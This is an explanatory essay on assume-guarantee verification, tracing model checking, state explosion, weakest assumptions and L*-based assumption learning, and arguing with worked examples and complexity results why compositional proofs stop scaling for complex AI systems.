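# Why assume-guarantee verification stops scaling for complex AI systems

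## Proving a system safe one component at a time

Assume-guarantee verification is a way of proving that a system of interacting parts is safe without examining the whole system at once. A verifier takes one part, writes down what it relies on the others to do, and proves that it behaves correctly whenever they do it. A separate proof then establishes that the others behave as described. The method comes from formal verification, a branch of computer science that seeks mathematical proof because testing can only sample a system's behaviour. It was developed to make proof feasible for systems too large to check whole. This makes it appealing for AI systems such as self-driving cars and groups of software agents, which have many parts. However, some of those parts learned their behaviour in training, so nobody wrote it down, and the description of what the other parts do can grow as complicated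 as the parts themselves.

### Checking a model exhaustively

Most work on the method builds on model checking, which Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States and Joseph Sifakis in France introduced independently in the early 1980s. A model checker is a program that takes a finite model of a system and a precise statement of correct behaviour, and searches the model's states for a violation. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis recount in *Turing Lecture* that earlier verification meant constructing proofs by hand, which did not scale to large programs. Model checking replaced this manual work with an automated search. When the search finds a violation, the checker also prints a counterexample, a concrete run of the model that ends in the fault, which hand proofs rarely provided. Clarke remarks that some people use model checking only for its counterexamples.

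Each component's model is a labelled transition system. *Learning to divide and conquer* (Păsăreanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues, 2008) defines this as a finite set of states, an alphabet of observable actions, a set of transitions between states under those actions, and an initial state. A component may also take internal steps that its surroundings cannot observe. A trace is the sequence of observable actions along some run from the initial state.

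Their running example is a small communication channel, which first appeared in Cobleigh, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu (2003), in *Learning Assumptions for Compositional Verification*. A component named Input receives a piece of data, sends it on, and waits for an acknowledgement. A component named Output receives what Input sent, produces an output, and acknowledges. The property, named Order, is that inputs and outputs alternate, with the input first. All three are machines with numbered states, and each starts in state 0:

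| Machine | From state 0 | From state 1 | From state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | input → 1 | send → 2 | ack → 0 |
| Output | send → 1 | output → 2 | ack → 0 |
| Order | input → 1 | output → 0 | (no such state) |

The composition Input ‖ Output runs the two components together. An action in both alphabets happens only when both components take it at the same time, and any other action can happen whenever the component that has it is ready. The components share *send* and *ack*, while only Input has *input* and only Output has *output*. A state of the composition is a pair of component states. Each component has three states, so there are nine pairs, but a run from the start visits only four of them, repeating the cycle *input*, *send*, *output*, *ack* forever.

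A safety property is a set of allowed traces, and a machine such as Order describes that set. A system satisfies Order if Order allows each of the system's traces after every action that Order does not mention is deleted. In practice, the checker adds an error state to Order, reached by any input or output that Order has no transition for (an output in state 0, an input in state 1). It then composes this extended machine with the system and searches for a run that reaches the error state. Input ‖ Output has no such run, so the channel satisfies Order.

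This is whole-system checking, which the literature calls monolithic: build the full composition and search it. For the channel it takes four steps.

### Ten billion states from ten small machines

The number of pairs was manageable with two components, but *n* components of *m* states each can have *m*ⁿ joint states. Ten components of ten states each can have ten billion, even though a description of all ten would fit on a page or two. Verification researchers call this growth state explosion. Data causes it too, since a counter of *n* bits has 2ⁿ states.

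The checker has to store the states it has explored, so it runs out of memory on large systems. Clarke and colleagues suggest that basic checking, which stores every state individually, may be adequate for systems of about a million states, a number that six components with ten states each can reach.

Symbolic model checking, which stores whole sets of states as compact logical formulas, raised the number of states that could be checked past 10²⁰ and later past 10¹²⁰. Those results come from systems regular enough for the formulas to stay short. Some ordinary circuits lack that regularity, and for the middle output bit of a multiplier, the standard representation grows exponentially whatever the variable order. State explosion is also unavoidable in the worst case if the complexity classes P and PSPACE differ, as is widely conjectured. In *Model Checking and Modular Verification* (1994),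 Grumberg and Long still found many realistic problems too large for symbolic methods. They wanted a technique to use alongside those methods, and the obvious candidate was the division into parts that the system's designers had already made.

### The triple and the rule

Proofs about each component alone cannot simply be added up to prove something about the whole system. Clarke, Long and McMillan (1989) pointed out in *Compositional model checking* that what is true of a component by itself often stops being true once the component joins a system. It is just as common for a component to look faulty in isolation only because the checker allows its surroundings to do anything, including things the real surroundings never do.

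Their answer was to compose each component with a small stand-in for its surroundings, which they called an interface process, and check that combination. Pnueli (1984), in *In Transition From Global to Modular Temporal Reasoning about Programs*, had already given the reasoning a logical form. By Grumberg and Long's account, a formula in his logic is a triple

⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩

where M is a component, P a property and A an assumption about M's surroundings. The triple is true if every system that contains M and satisfies A also satisfies P. P is then what M guarantees, on condition of A. Writing "true" in place of A means that there is no condition.

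This definition covers infinitely many possible systems, which cannot be checked one by one, but for safety properties a single finite search is enough. Păsăreanu and colleagues write the assumption A as a machine of the same kind as the components and prove that the triple holds exactly when the error state of P is unreachable in A ‖ M ‖ P. Searching this one combination covers every case because A can do everything that any surroundings that satisfy the assumption can do at the interface, the set of actions through which M and its surroundings affect each other.

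With triples in hand, the simplest proof for two components M₁ and M₂ has two premises:

1. ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩: under the assumption A, M₁ satisfies P.
2. ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩: M₂ satisfies A, with no condition.

From these follows ⟨true⟩ M₁ ‖ M₂ ⟨P⟩: the system satisfies the property. Neither premise involves composing M₁ with M₂.

The rule is sound, meaning that it never yields a false conclusion, because composition can remove behaviour from a component but cannot add any. M₁ may block a shared action and make M₂ wait, but it cannot make M₂ take a step that M₂ could not take alone. So if M₂ satisfies A alone, it still satisfies A when composed with M₁, and the combined system satisfies A. By premise 1, every system that contains M₁ and satisfies A also satisfies P, so the combined system satisfies P.

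The argument works because a safety property only rules out behaviours, so removing behaviours from a system that satisfies the property cannot make the system violate it. Other kinds of property do not carry over so easily. For example, Input alone can always get back to its initial state, but it cannot always do so when combined with a partner that never acknowledges, because it then waits forever in state 2. Grumberg and Long removed statements about what *can* happen from their logic so that whatever holds of a component would hold of every system containing it. However, a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property, so a proof by this rule does not show that the system ever does its work.

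### The channel, proved in two halves

For the channel, let M₁ be Input, M₂ be Output and P be Order. With no assumption, the check on Input fails immediately. Order mentions *output*, an action Input doesn't take part in, so an unconstrained environment can produce an output before any input. Giannakopoulou's *Automating Compositional Verification* lists this run and a longer one: input, send, output, output. Păsăreanu and colleagues found a different failure when they assumed that no output ever occurs. In the run input, send, ack, input, an acknowledgement arrives before any output, which lets Input start again, so two inputs occur in a row.

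None of these runs can happen in the real channel, because Output does not behave that way. The assumption has to carry just enough information about Output to exclude them, and a machine with two states suffices:

- In state 0, *send* leads to state 1 and *ack* changes nothing. An *output* here breaks the assumption.
- In state 1, *output* leads back to state 0, and so does another *send*. An *ack* here breaks the assumption.

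In essence, Output acknowledges only after it has produced its output, and it produces one only after a send. The odd item is the second *send*, which returns the machine to state 0 and so makes an acknowledgement legal with nothing produced. It does no harm. Input never sends twice without an acknowledgement in between, so the case cannot arise, and the assumption can afford to be wrong about it. (A learning algorithm constructed this machine, which may be why it has a corner that no person would have drawn.)

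The check on Input begins in a state where only an input can occur, because the assumption excludes an output and Input is not ready to send. After the input comes the send, which moves the assumption to its state 1. There an acknowledgement would break the assumption, so the only possible step is an output, which Order allows at this point. Input is then still waiting and the assumption is back in state 0. A second output would break the assumption, so the only possible step is the acknowledgement, which returns everything to the start. The search has visited four joint states without reaching the error. The check on Output is easier because Output repeats send, output, ack forever, and the assumption allows that sequence. Both premises hold, so the channel satisfies Order.

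Checking the components separately saved no work here. Whole-system checking visited four joint states, while the check on Input also visited four and the check on Output added three more. The assumption has two states and Output has only three, so replacing Output with the assumption could not save much.

Checking one component at a time saves work when the rest of the system is large but the assumption about it is small. Giannakopoulou reports an example from a NASA model of autonomous rendezvous and docking in space, which included control software, a state estimator and four types of sensor. Checking the whole system at once ran out of memory after more than 13 million states. The component-by-component proof finished in seconds, and its largest single search covered fewer than 60,000 states. This is one favourable case, and she calls the techniques "not a panacea", adding that they work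 well when the interfaces and assumptions are small.

### What an assumption has to do

An assumption must exclude enough behavior for M₁ to satisfy the property, while allowing everything that M₂ actually does. Cobleigh and colleagues blamed these two requirements for the method's limited practical use up to then, since people had to find a suitable assumption by hand.

If Output is replaced with a variant that can accept several sends before it produces anything, the channel still satisfies Order, because Input never sends twice in a row. But the two-state assumption no longer works. The variant can perform send, send, output, and after two sends the assumption machine is back in state 0, where it does not allow an output. This flaw was harmless with the original Output, but now it makes the proof fail even though the system is correct. Păsăreanu and colleagues had to revise the assumption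 two more times, and ended with the weakest assumption, which allows exactly those environments in which Input satisfies Order. The size of a workable assumption therefore depends on what the real environment can do at the interface, including things it never gets the chance to do.

M₂ itself always works as the assumption. Premise 2 then holds trivially, so the rule is complete, meaning that some assumption proves the property whenever the system satisfies it. But with M₂ as the assumption, premise 1 requires searching M₂ composed with M₁, which is the same as checking the whole system. The rule saves work only if a much smaller assumption than M₂ is enough.

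The founding papers predicted that the assumptions about a component's environment would usually be simpler than the environment itself. Clarke, Long and McMillan described their interface processes as "typically much simpler than the full environment of the component." This expectation is reasonable, since most of a component's internal behavior is not visible at its boundary, and a single property concerns only part of what is visible. Two decades later, in the Turing Lecture, Sifakis judged that the results had not met the early expectations, partly because constructing the assumptions, when it is possible at all, may take as much work as checking the whole system.

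## How large an assumption must be

The two premises of the rule set a minimum size for the assumption, and for some pairs of components that minimum is about the size of M₂.

### What each premise demands

An assumption about M₂ only has to mention the actions through which M₂ can affect the proof. Păsăreanu and colleagues call the set of these actions the interface alphabet. It contains every observable action of M₂ that also belongs to M₁ or to the property P, written (αM₁ ∪ αP) ∩ αM₂, where αM is the set of observable actions of M. For the channel, it consists of *send*, *ack* and *output*, and *output* is included only because Order mentions it.

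The assumption A must allow every sequence of interface actions that M₂ can perform alone, and exclude every sequence that could lead M₁ to violate the property.

If M₂ can continue with *x* after one of its histories, *s*, but *x* after another, *t*, would lead M₁ to violate the property, then A must allow *x* after *s* and exclude it after *t*. What a machine can do next depends only on its current state, so *s* must be able to bring A to a state that *t* cannot. A must therefore preserve every distinction in M₂ that matters to M₁, and the proof rule does not limit how many there are. If M₁ depends on all of them, the rules for interacting with M₂ are as complex as M₂.

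### The weakest assumption

Many assumptions can satisfy both premises. The strictest allows exactly what M₂ does at the interface. The loosest, called the weakest assumption, excludes a sequence of interface actions only if M₁ could violate P while following it. *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu, 2013) characterises the weakest assumption as both safe, meaning that M₁ satisfies P under it, and permissive, meaning that every environment in which M₁ satisfies P also satisfies the assumption.

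For a given interface alphabet, this definition refers only to M₁ and P, so a tool can construct the weakest assumption without knowing M₂. *Assumption Generation for Software Component Verification* (Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Barringer, 2002) shows how. One of its examples is a writer that updates a shared variable while holding a lock. The property is that the writer and its environment are never both in their critical sections, the code that uses the variable.

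Their tool first composes the component with the property and hides the actions that the environment can't control. Next it marks as an error every state from which the component could reach the error by internal steps alone, since no environment could prevent that. It then makes the machine deterministic, so that each sequence of actions leads to a single state, and treats any sequence that might lead to the error as one that does. Finally, it adds a "sink" state for behaviour that the component never takes part in and deletes the error state. For the writer, this leaves four states: the environment does not hold the lock, it holds the lock, it is in its critical section with the lock, and the sink. The resulting assumption amounts to the rule any programmer would have given, that the environment should enter its critical section only while it holds the lock.

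When Giannakopoulou and colleagues applied the tool to the control software of an experimental Mars rover, they expected the same rule but got a looser one with twelve states. An environment that holds the lock and has written a value to the variable can only read the same value back. The assumption included this fact and sent any other reading to the sink because it would never occur. The weakest assumption records everything that M₁ makes possible or impossible, including facts that no proof about the actual M₂ would need.

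The last step, making the machine deterministic, can also turn *n* states into up to 2ⁿ. The weakest assumption can therefore be far larger than M₂, and *Verification of Asynchronous Systems with an Unspecified Component* (2017) notes that computing it may exhaust the available memory.

A proof rarely needs the weakest assumption. The learning method that Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu describe tries larger and larger assumptions and stops at the first that settles whether the property holds, so its result never has more states than the weakest assumption. According to *Assume, Guarantee or Repair* (2022), the learned assumption is often much smaller than both the weakest assumption and M₂, although measured sizes range from one state to several hundred.

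Leaving actions out of the alphabet can shrink the assumption further. Păsăreanu and colleagues describe a server that grants two clients the use of a shared resource. The property to verify is that only one client has the resource at a time. With the clients as M₁ and the server as M₂, the interface alphabet has eight actions: request, grant, deny and cancel for each client. Their method learned an assumption with eight states over this alphabet, and one with three states over grants and cancellations alone. Three states are enough to record which client, if either, has the resource.

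Cutting too much from the alphabet can make the check report a violation that cannot happen. For example, if client 2's cancellation is missing, client 2 can get the resource and give it up before client 1 gets it, yet both clients appear to have it at the same time.

### The rule's completeness is cheap

The rule is complete only because M₂ itself can serve as the assumption A, but that choice saves no work over checking the whole system. It can even take more work if M₂ is nondeterministic, because premise 2 treats A as a property and tools normally require properties to be deterministic. Making M₂ deterministic can multiply its states.

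*Assume-Guarantee Verification of Strategic Ability* (2023) analyses the complexity of verifying what a group of agents can bring about together. The complexity depends on the size of the group's own modules, the size of the assumptions and the length of the formula. As the assumptions grow, the worst-case complexity becomes the same as for ordinary model checking of the entire system. According to the paper, however, many systems allow assumptions exponentially smaller than the full model, which reduces the complexity exponentially.

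### A stored word

Let M₂ be a memory cell that holds one word of *b* bits. For each word *v* there is an action store(*v*), which puts *v* into the empty cell, and an action return(*v*), which gives *v* back and empties the cell. M₁ takes part in both actions, keeps its own copy of the stored word, and signals an error if the returned word is different. The property P is that no error occurs. The system satisfies P because M₂ always returns the word it stored.

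Premise 2 forces A to allow store(*v*) followed by return(*v*) for every word *v*. Premise 1 forces A to exclude store(*v*) followed by return(*w*) whenever *v* and *w* differ, because M₁ would then signal an error.

For each word *v*, A has a run that performs store(*v*) and then return(*v*), passing through some state in between. There are 2ᵇ words, so if A has fewer than 2ᵇ states, two different words *v* and *w* must share an in-between state. A can then reach that state by store(*v*) and leave it by return(*w*), which it has to exclude. So A needs at least 2ᵇ states, which is 256 for 8-bit words and 65,536 for 16-bit words.

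The argument holds even if A is nondeterministic, because it uses only one run per word. Glaister and Shallit (1996) proved a general theorem of this kind for nondeterministic machines in *A lower bound technique for the size of nondeterministic finite automata*. The pairs (store(*v*), return(*v*)) form what later work calls a fooling set. The machine must accept store(*v*) followed by return(*v*), but swapping halves between two pairs gives a sequence it must reject, so it needs at least as many states as there are pairs. The step about the shared state follows the short proof in *On the state complexity of closures and interiors of regular languages* (2014).

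M₂ has 2ᵇ + 1 states, one for the empty cell and one for each word. An assumption can have exactly 2ᵇ states, because its starting state can double as the state for one of the words. It then allows that word to come back before anything has gone in, which is harmless because M₁ takes no part in such a return. For 16-bit words, the smallest possible assumption therefore has only one state fewer than M₂'s 65,537. Checking the whole system also visits 65,537 states, since the two components are either both empty or both holding the same word. Checking M₁ under the assumption visits just as many, and premise 2 must still be checked.

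Now suppose M₂ is the same memory cell as before, but M₁ records only whether the stored word contains an even or an odd number of ones, and signals an error if the returned word differs in that respect. A then only has to distinguish even from odd, so two states are enough for words of any length. The even state is also the start state.

Premise 2 still requires a pass through all the states of M₂, so the small assumption pays off only when M₁ has states of its own to multiply them by. Suppose that M₁ also runs a counter with 1,000 states that advances independently of the memory. For 16-bit words, the numbers of states visited are:

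| What M₁ compares | Smallest assumption | Whole-system check | Premise 1 | Premise 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole word | 65,536 | 65,537,000 | 65,537,000 | 65,537 |
| Even or odd | 2 | 65,537,000 | 3,000 | 65,537 |

The memory and the whole-system check are the same size in both rows, which differ only in how many bits of the memory M₁ relies on. The proof by parts takes about a thousandth of the work of the whole-system check when M₁ relies on one bit, and slightly more work than that check when M₁ relies on all sixteen. The size of an assumption depends on how much of one component's state the other relies on, so a component with millions of states may need only a two-state assumption.

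Symbolic methods make this example easy, but they don't give the proof by parts an advantage over searching the whole system. The large assumption can be stated briefly as "the cell returns the word that went in." A symbolic checker can represent it with a formula that compares the two words bit by bit, which grows only in proportion to their length, provided that matching bits sit next to each other in the variable order. The same formula also shortens the whole-system search.

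### More than two components

Păsăreanu and colleagues extend the rule to *n* components by applying it repeatedly. They separate M₁ from the rest, treat the rest as one large component, and find an assumption A₁ under which M₁ satisfies P. It remains to show that the rest satisfies A₁, which is a verification problem of the same form with A₁ as the property. So they separate M₂ from the rest, and continue to the last component:

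⟨A₁⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩, ⟨A₂⟩ M₂ ⟨A₁⟩, … , ⟨true⟩ Mₙ ⟨Aₙ₋₁⟩

Each assumption Aⱼ stands for the combination of all the components after Mⱼ. With ten components of ten states each, A₁ replaces a composition of nine components, which can have a billion states. The method works if a small machine can summarise how those nine behave at their shared boundary with M₁.

Complexity in one assumption can also carry over to the next. Giannakopoulou and colleagues describe an assumption as the part of the property that a component leaves for its environment to satisfy. If A₁ makes a distinction that M₂ cannot uphold by itself, A₂ must make a corresponding distinction, which M₃ or a later component must uphold. M₂ may add requirements of its own. They warn that assumptions can gradually grow as this continues, a problem known as "property explosion".

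The interface alphabets depend on how the components connect. The alphabet of Aⱼ consists of the actions that the first *j* components share with the later ones, along with any actions of the later ones that P mentions. In a chain of ten components, where each communicates only with its neighbours, only one of the nine links crosses the boundary between the first *j* components and the rest. If all ten communicate with each other, 25 of the 45 links cross that boundary when *j* = 5.

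Dense connections can also force an assumption to describe several components together, a difficulty that counting links does not show. Suppose that two components take turns sending messages to a third. Separate descriptions can say only that each sender sometimes sends, so an assumption has to describe both together to express that they never send at the same time. Zheng, Yao and Yoneda, in *Modular Model Checking of Large Asynchronous Designs with Efficient Abstraction Refinement*, met this problem in circuits whose parts have several neighbours that also interact with each other. A check that ignores the interactions among neighbours leaves impossible behaviour in the component and produces many false alarms. Including all of them gives the component's exact context, but the component in that context may be as complex as the whole system. In a chain, a component's two neighbours have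 no direct link, although they can still influence each other through the component.

The order in which the verifier removes components also matters. In a chain of ten, removing the odd-numbered components first puts all nine links across the boundary after the fifth step. Păsăreanu and colleagues generated every order and kept the one whose interface alphabets had the smallest total size. But ten components have more than 3.6 million orders, and for some of their larger systems they could not generate them all, so they reused the best order from a smaller version of the same model.

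The wiring determines the size of the alphabets but not the number of states. In a fully connected system where each component needs only that the others never send a malformed message, every assumption can have a single state. A chain can pass the stored word through its relays to a memory at the far end. If M₁ compares the whole word when it comes back, each assumption along the chain needs at least 2ᵇ states, even though each boundary has only one link.

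### Do well-designed systems avoid the problem?

One could object that nobody would design a system like the stored-word example, since engineers divide systems into components so that each can ignore most of what the others do, and the assumptions should then be small. Giannakopoulou and colleagues defend their method in this way. They concede that making a machine deterministic is exponential in the worst case, but expect this to be uncommon in practice, particularly for modules that interact with their environment through limited interfaces. In the rover study, the nondeterminism almost disappeared before that step began. They also say that in well-designed architectures, a component's state space does not generally explode when the component is examined out of context.

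This judgement rests on experience and a small number of models, and it is plausible for systems like theirs, where the components coordinate through locks. But a "narrow interface" can mean either that there are few actions at the boundary or that one component relies little on the state of the other, and only the second keeps assumptions small. Suppose M₁ and the memory exchange the word one bit at a time. For 16-bit words, the interface then shrinks from 131,072 actions to four (store 0, store 1, return 0, return 1). But after the bits of *v* have gone in, the assumption must still allow *v* to come out and exclude every other word, so it still needs at least 65,536 states. Having fewer actions limits how much information can cross the boundary in one step, but information can still accumulate over many steps.

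The objection is weaker for safety properties, because they often depend on several components at once. Rushby (2011) argues in *Composing Safe Systems* that safety, by most definitions, emerges from the interactions of many components. He attributes failures of composed systems to unexpected interactions, which can occur through unknown pathways or take unexpected forms along known ones. Partitioning, which isolates components that share hardware, can close off unknown pathways, but the assumptions must still describe what components do along the known ones.

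Rushby's example is a self-checking pair, a common protection against hardware faults. A distributor, which can be as simple as a solder joint between two wires, delivers an input *x* to two identical processors. Both compute the same function *f* of *x*, and a checker compares their results. If they agree, the checker passes one on, and if they differ, it raises a fault flag. Rushby used a model checker to test the claim that the output is correct whenever the flag is down. Each time it found a counterexample, he added the missing assumption and ran it again.

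He needed four assumptions before the claim held. One, obvious from the start, was that two faulty processors must not produce the same wrong answer. Another rules out a case in which both processors work perfectly, but the distributor sends them two different wrong inputs, *y* and *z*, that happen to give f(y) = f(z) ≠ f(x). The checker then sees two matching results and passes on a wrong answer.

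The boundary here is a few wires, but the assumption relates the values on two of them to the function that both processors compute. Rushby points out that this case can be removed by having each processor also send its input to the checker, which raises the flag if the inputs differ. This change adds data to the interface but makes the assumption simpler.

Large assumptions also occur at carefully designed boundaries. *Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope* discusses verified systems built in layers, where an application is written in a programming language that a compiler translates for the hardware. The language definition is the contract between the layers, which the application's proof assumes and the compiler's proof guarantees. This definition can fill a book, while the description of the program may fit on a page. A single program uses only part of the language and could rely on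 a smaller assumption, but all programs can share the full definition.

The essay's main point is that nobody has to trust the book. If one proof covers every layer, any mistake in the definition that affects the final result will make the proof fail on one side or the other. Someone still has to write the definition and prove the compiler correct against it.

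## The cost of finding and checking assumptions

An assume-guarantee proof requires finding an assumption A and checking the two components, M₁ and M₂, against it. When A is a small machine, the check takes little computation, because the checker searches at most |A| × |M₁| × |P| joint states for premise 1 and |A| × |M₂| for premise 2, where |M| is the number of states of M. Finding such a machine can still take more work than checking the whole system. If A is a logical formula, the check can take most of the work, because a one-line formula can represent an enormous machine.

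### Separating two sets of sequences

Gupta, McMillan and Fu (2007) pointed out in *Automated Assumption Generation for Compositional Verification* that finding an assumption is a known problem in automata theory, which is to find a machine that accepts every sequence in one set and rejects every sequence in another. They call such a machine a separating automaton. Here it must accept every sequence M₂ can produce and reject every sequence that would let M₁ violate the property. If a sequence belongs to both sets, no separating automaton exists, and that sequence is a real violation.

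Many sequences belong to neither set. In the channel, Output never performs *send, send*, and Input would not violate the property if Output did, so the assumption can either allow or forbid that sequence. This freedom makes small assumptions possible, but it makes the smallest one hard to find, because merging two histories into one state limits which others can be merged later.

For deterministic automata, finding the smallest separating automaton is NP-complete. It is among the hardest problems in NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. No known algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time.

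### Learning the channel's assumption

Cobleigh and colleagues avoided this difficulty by not looking for the smallest assumption. They adapted L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987 for learning an unknown machine by asking questions about it. In their version, the unknown machine is the weakest assumption, and a model checker answers the questions. Păsăreanu and colleagues describe two kinds of question.

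A membership query tests whether the assumption should allow a particular sequence. The checker builds an environment that can perform only this sequence, combines it with M₁, and looks for a violation of P. If there is none, the assumption should allow the sequence.

A conjecture is a complete candidate assumption, which has to pass two tests, called oracles:

- **Oracle 1** checks premise 1. If M₁ can violate P under the conjecture, the conjecture allows something harmful, and the checker returns the offending sequence to L*.
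- **Oracle 2** checks premise 2. If M₂ can do something that the conjecture excludes, the checker runs that sequence against M₁. If M₁ then violates P, the system has a real fault and the search ends. Otherwise the conjecture was too strict, and the sequence goes back to L*.

For the channel, M₁ is Input, M₂ is Output, and the interface actions are *send*, *output* and *ack*. L* first queries the empty sequence and the three single actions. The answer is yes for the empty sequence, *send* and *ack*, and no for *output*, because an output before any input violates Order. Three more queries show that a sequence starting with *output* stays forbidden whichever action comes next. Nothing yet distinguishes the permitted sequences, so L* puts them all in one state. Its first conjecture allows *send* and *ack* at any time and never allows *output*.

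Oracle 1 rejects this conjecture with the run *input, send, ack, input*, which is *send, ack* at the interface. L* then looks for the point where the conjecture went wrong. The conjecture treats the history *send* like the empty history, but an acknowledgement is harmless after the empty history, when Input is not waiting for one, and harmful after *send*. L* therefore adds *ack* as a test for every history:

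| History | Allowed? | Allowed with *ack* added? | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | yes | yes | 0 |
| send | yes | no | 1 |
| output | no | no | excluded |
| ack | yes | yes | 0 |
| send, output | yes | yes | 0 |
| send, send | yes | yes | 0 |
| send, ack | no | no | excluded |

Histories with the same answers share a state, which produces the two-state assumption used earlier to prove the channel correct. The table also shows why this assumption oddly returns to state 0 after *send, send*. Input cannot send twice in a row, so the checker finds no violation whatever comes next. These answers match those for the empty history, so L* assigns both histories to state 0.

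This conjecture passes both oracles, so the proof is complete. L* has queried 17 different sequences and made two conjectures to verify a system with four joint states, which a checker could have visited directly.

In the variant where Output accepts several sends, the same conjecture passes Oracle 1 but fails Oracle 2, and L* reaches the weakest assumption two conjectures later.

### The number of questions

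If the weakest assumption has *n* states, L* makes at most *n* − 1 wrong conjectures, because each conjecture has more states than the last and none has more than *n*. The number of membership queries is O(kn² + n log m), where *k* is the number of interface actions, *m* is the length of the longest counterexample, and O(…) leaves out constant factors. The kn² term is the size of the table, which holds up to *n* histories, each extended by *k* actions and tested with up to *n* continuations. The n log m term comes from using binary search to locate the error in each counterexample.

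This bound is polynomial, but *n* and *k* can be very large. In the stored-word example, *n* is about 2ᵇ, and *k* is 2ᵇ⁺¹ because each word has a store and a return action. The leading term is 2³ᵇ⁺¹, which is 2²⁵ (about 34 million) for 8-bit words and 2⁴⁹ (about 560 trillion) for 16-bit words. At a million queries per second, the 16-bit case would take almost 18 years, while checking the whole system visits 65,537 states.

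The bound is realistic in this case. A continuation can distinguish two stored words only if it begins by returning one of them, so the table needs nearly one column per word. Every extension of a harmful sequence is also harmful, so a tool could fill in almost half of the entries without a query, but this would only reduce the number of queries from about 2⁴⁹ to about 2⁴⁸.

The number of checks multiplies further when a system has more than two components. With ten components, Oracle 2 has to check each conjecture about M₁'s environment against the other nine components together. It does this by learning an assumption for M₂, then one for M₃, and so on, and it repeats the process for every conjecture it receives. If three conjectures reached Oracle 2 at each of the nine levels, the last level alone would need 3⁹ = 19,683 checks.

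### Looking for the smallest assumption

L* does not guarantee that the assumption it produces is close to the smallest possible. The checker must answer yes or no even for sequences that a valid assumption could either allow or forbid. Păsăreanu and colleagues answer yes, which steers L* towards the weakest assumption. Gupta and colleagues describe a version that answers no, which steers it towards M₂'s own behaviour. A much smaller machine may lie between the two, but L* finds it only if one of its conjectures happens to be that machine.

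The test circuits had three shift registers in a row, and the property to verify was that a certain symbol leaves the last register only if it has entered the first. An assumption about the middle register needs only three states to express that the symbol cannot come out before it has gone in. The L* implementation finished within the time limit on only one of these circuits, where it learned an assumption with 65 states, as many as the middle register's own machine.

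Their alternative collects examples of sequences that the assumption must allow or exclude, finds the smallest machine that agrees with all of them, and tests it against both premises. If a test fails, the counterexample becomes a new example. Every correct assumption agrees with the examples, so no guess is larger than the smallest correct assumption, and the first guess to pass both tests is as small as a correct assumption can be. Finding the smallest machine that agrees with a set of examples is NP-complete, and they use a SAT solver for that step, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true.

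Gupta and colleagues defend this use of an exponential method. The original verification problem is already PSPACE-complete when circuits describe the components, and they saw no reason to require a sub-problem to be easier than the problem it helps solve. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input, with no limit on time. If the assumption is small, the computation grows with the sum of the components' state counts instead of their product. For two circuits with 20 bits of state each, the sum is about two million and the product is about a trillion. If the assumption has to be as large as the component, however, the computation is exponential in the component's state count, which is itself exponential in its number of state bits.

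*Learning Minimal Separating DFA's for Compositional Verification* (Chen, Farzan and colleagues, 2009) presents an algorithm that accepts "don't care" as an answer to a membership query when a sequence can be either included or excluded. The algorithm then looks for the smallest machine that agrees with all the definite answers. The number of membership queries grows roughly with (|B₁| × |B₂|)², where B₁ is the smallest deterministic machine describing M₂, and B₂ is the smallest one describing how M₁ can violate the property. This is far fewer than the exponential number that the method of Gupta and colleagues can need. But the product |B₁| × |B₂| can be comparable to the size of the whole system, and the bound squares it.

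The final minimisation also still takes a lot of computation. For actual verification problems, Chen and colleagues replaced it with a heuristic that usually finds a small assumption, but not necessarily the smallest. The heuristic version did better than the other learning methods on 30 of 49 benchmark problems.

*Automatic Synthesis of Assumptions for Compositional Model Checking* (Finkbeiner, Schewe and Brill, 2006) avoids making machines deterministic by constructing the assumption from M₂ with some of its states merged. The method merges two states if the system can reach both in combination with exactly the same states of M₁ and P, or if, for every state of M₁ and P, either both can lead to a violation or neither can. Merging never removes behaviour, so premise 2 holds automatically. In the paper's example, a protocol that keeps two processes from using a resource at the same time,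 merging reduces one process from nine states to three.

The construction takes time proportional to |M₁| × |M₂| × log|M₂| × |P|, slightly more than the whole-system check it would replace. Finkbeiner and colleagues therefore recommend the basic version for documentation, and for certificates that a different checker can use to repeat the proof. To save time, they replace M₁ with an abstraction, a simpler model that includes all of M₁'s behaviour, and refine it in steps. Two states merge only if both are certain to lead to a violation or neither can lead to one. The user can stop after any step and still have a sound assumption, though perhaps a larger one than necessary. Finkbeiner, Peter and Schewe later implemented this method in *RESY*, a tool that works with the model checker SPIN.

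For 16-bit stored words, the basic construction takes about 2³⁶ steps, far below the 2⁴⁹ queries of L*. But M₁ relies on the whole word, so no two states of the memory can merge, and the resulting assumption is no smaller than the memory.

### Checking against a formula

People who write assumptions by hand often prefer a temporal logic, a language for describing behaviour over time. Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes single runs, as in "every request eventually receives an answer". Computation tree logic (CTL) describes branching futures, and can express that it is always possible to return to the start. Grumberg and Long introduced ∀CTL for reasoning about components. It keeps only CTL's statements about all runs. ∀CTL* is a richer version that also covers LTL.

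Vardi (1995), in *On the complexity of modular model checking*, analysed the case of an LTL assumption and a CTL guarantee. His algorithm takes time linear in the size of the component and of the guarantee, but doubly exponential in the size of the assumption, which means that it grows like 2^(2ⁿ):

| n | 2ⁿ | 2^(2ⁿ) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 5 | 32 | 4,294,967,296 |

Doubling the size of the component doubles the time, but adding one to *n* squares the doubly exponential factor. One exponential comes from translating the formula into an automaton, and the other from making that automaton deterministic so that it can follow every branch of the component's behaviour at once.

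Vardi also proved that the problem is EXPSPACE-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems solvable with memory exponential in the size of the input. Some problems in that class provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so no algorithm can solve every instance of this one in polynomial time. For NP-complete problems, the same conclusion would depend on the unproven conjecture that P ≠ NP.

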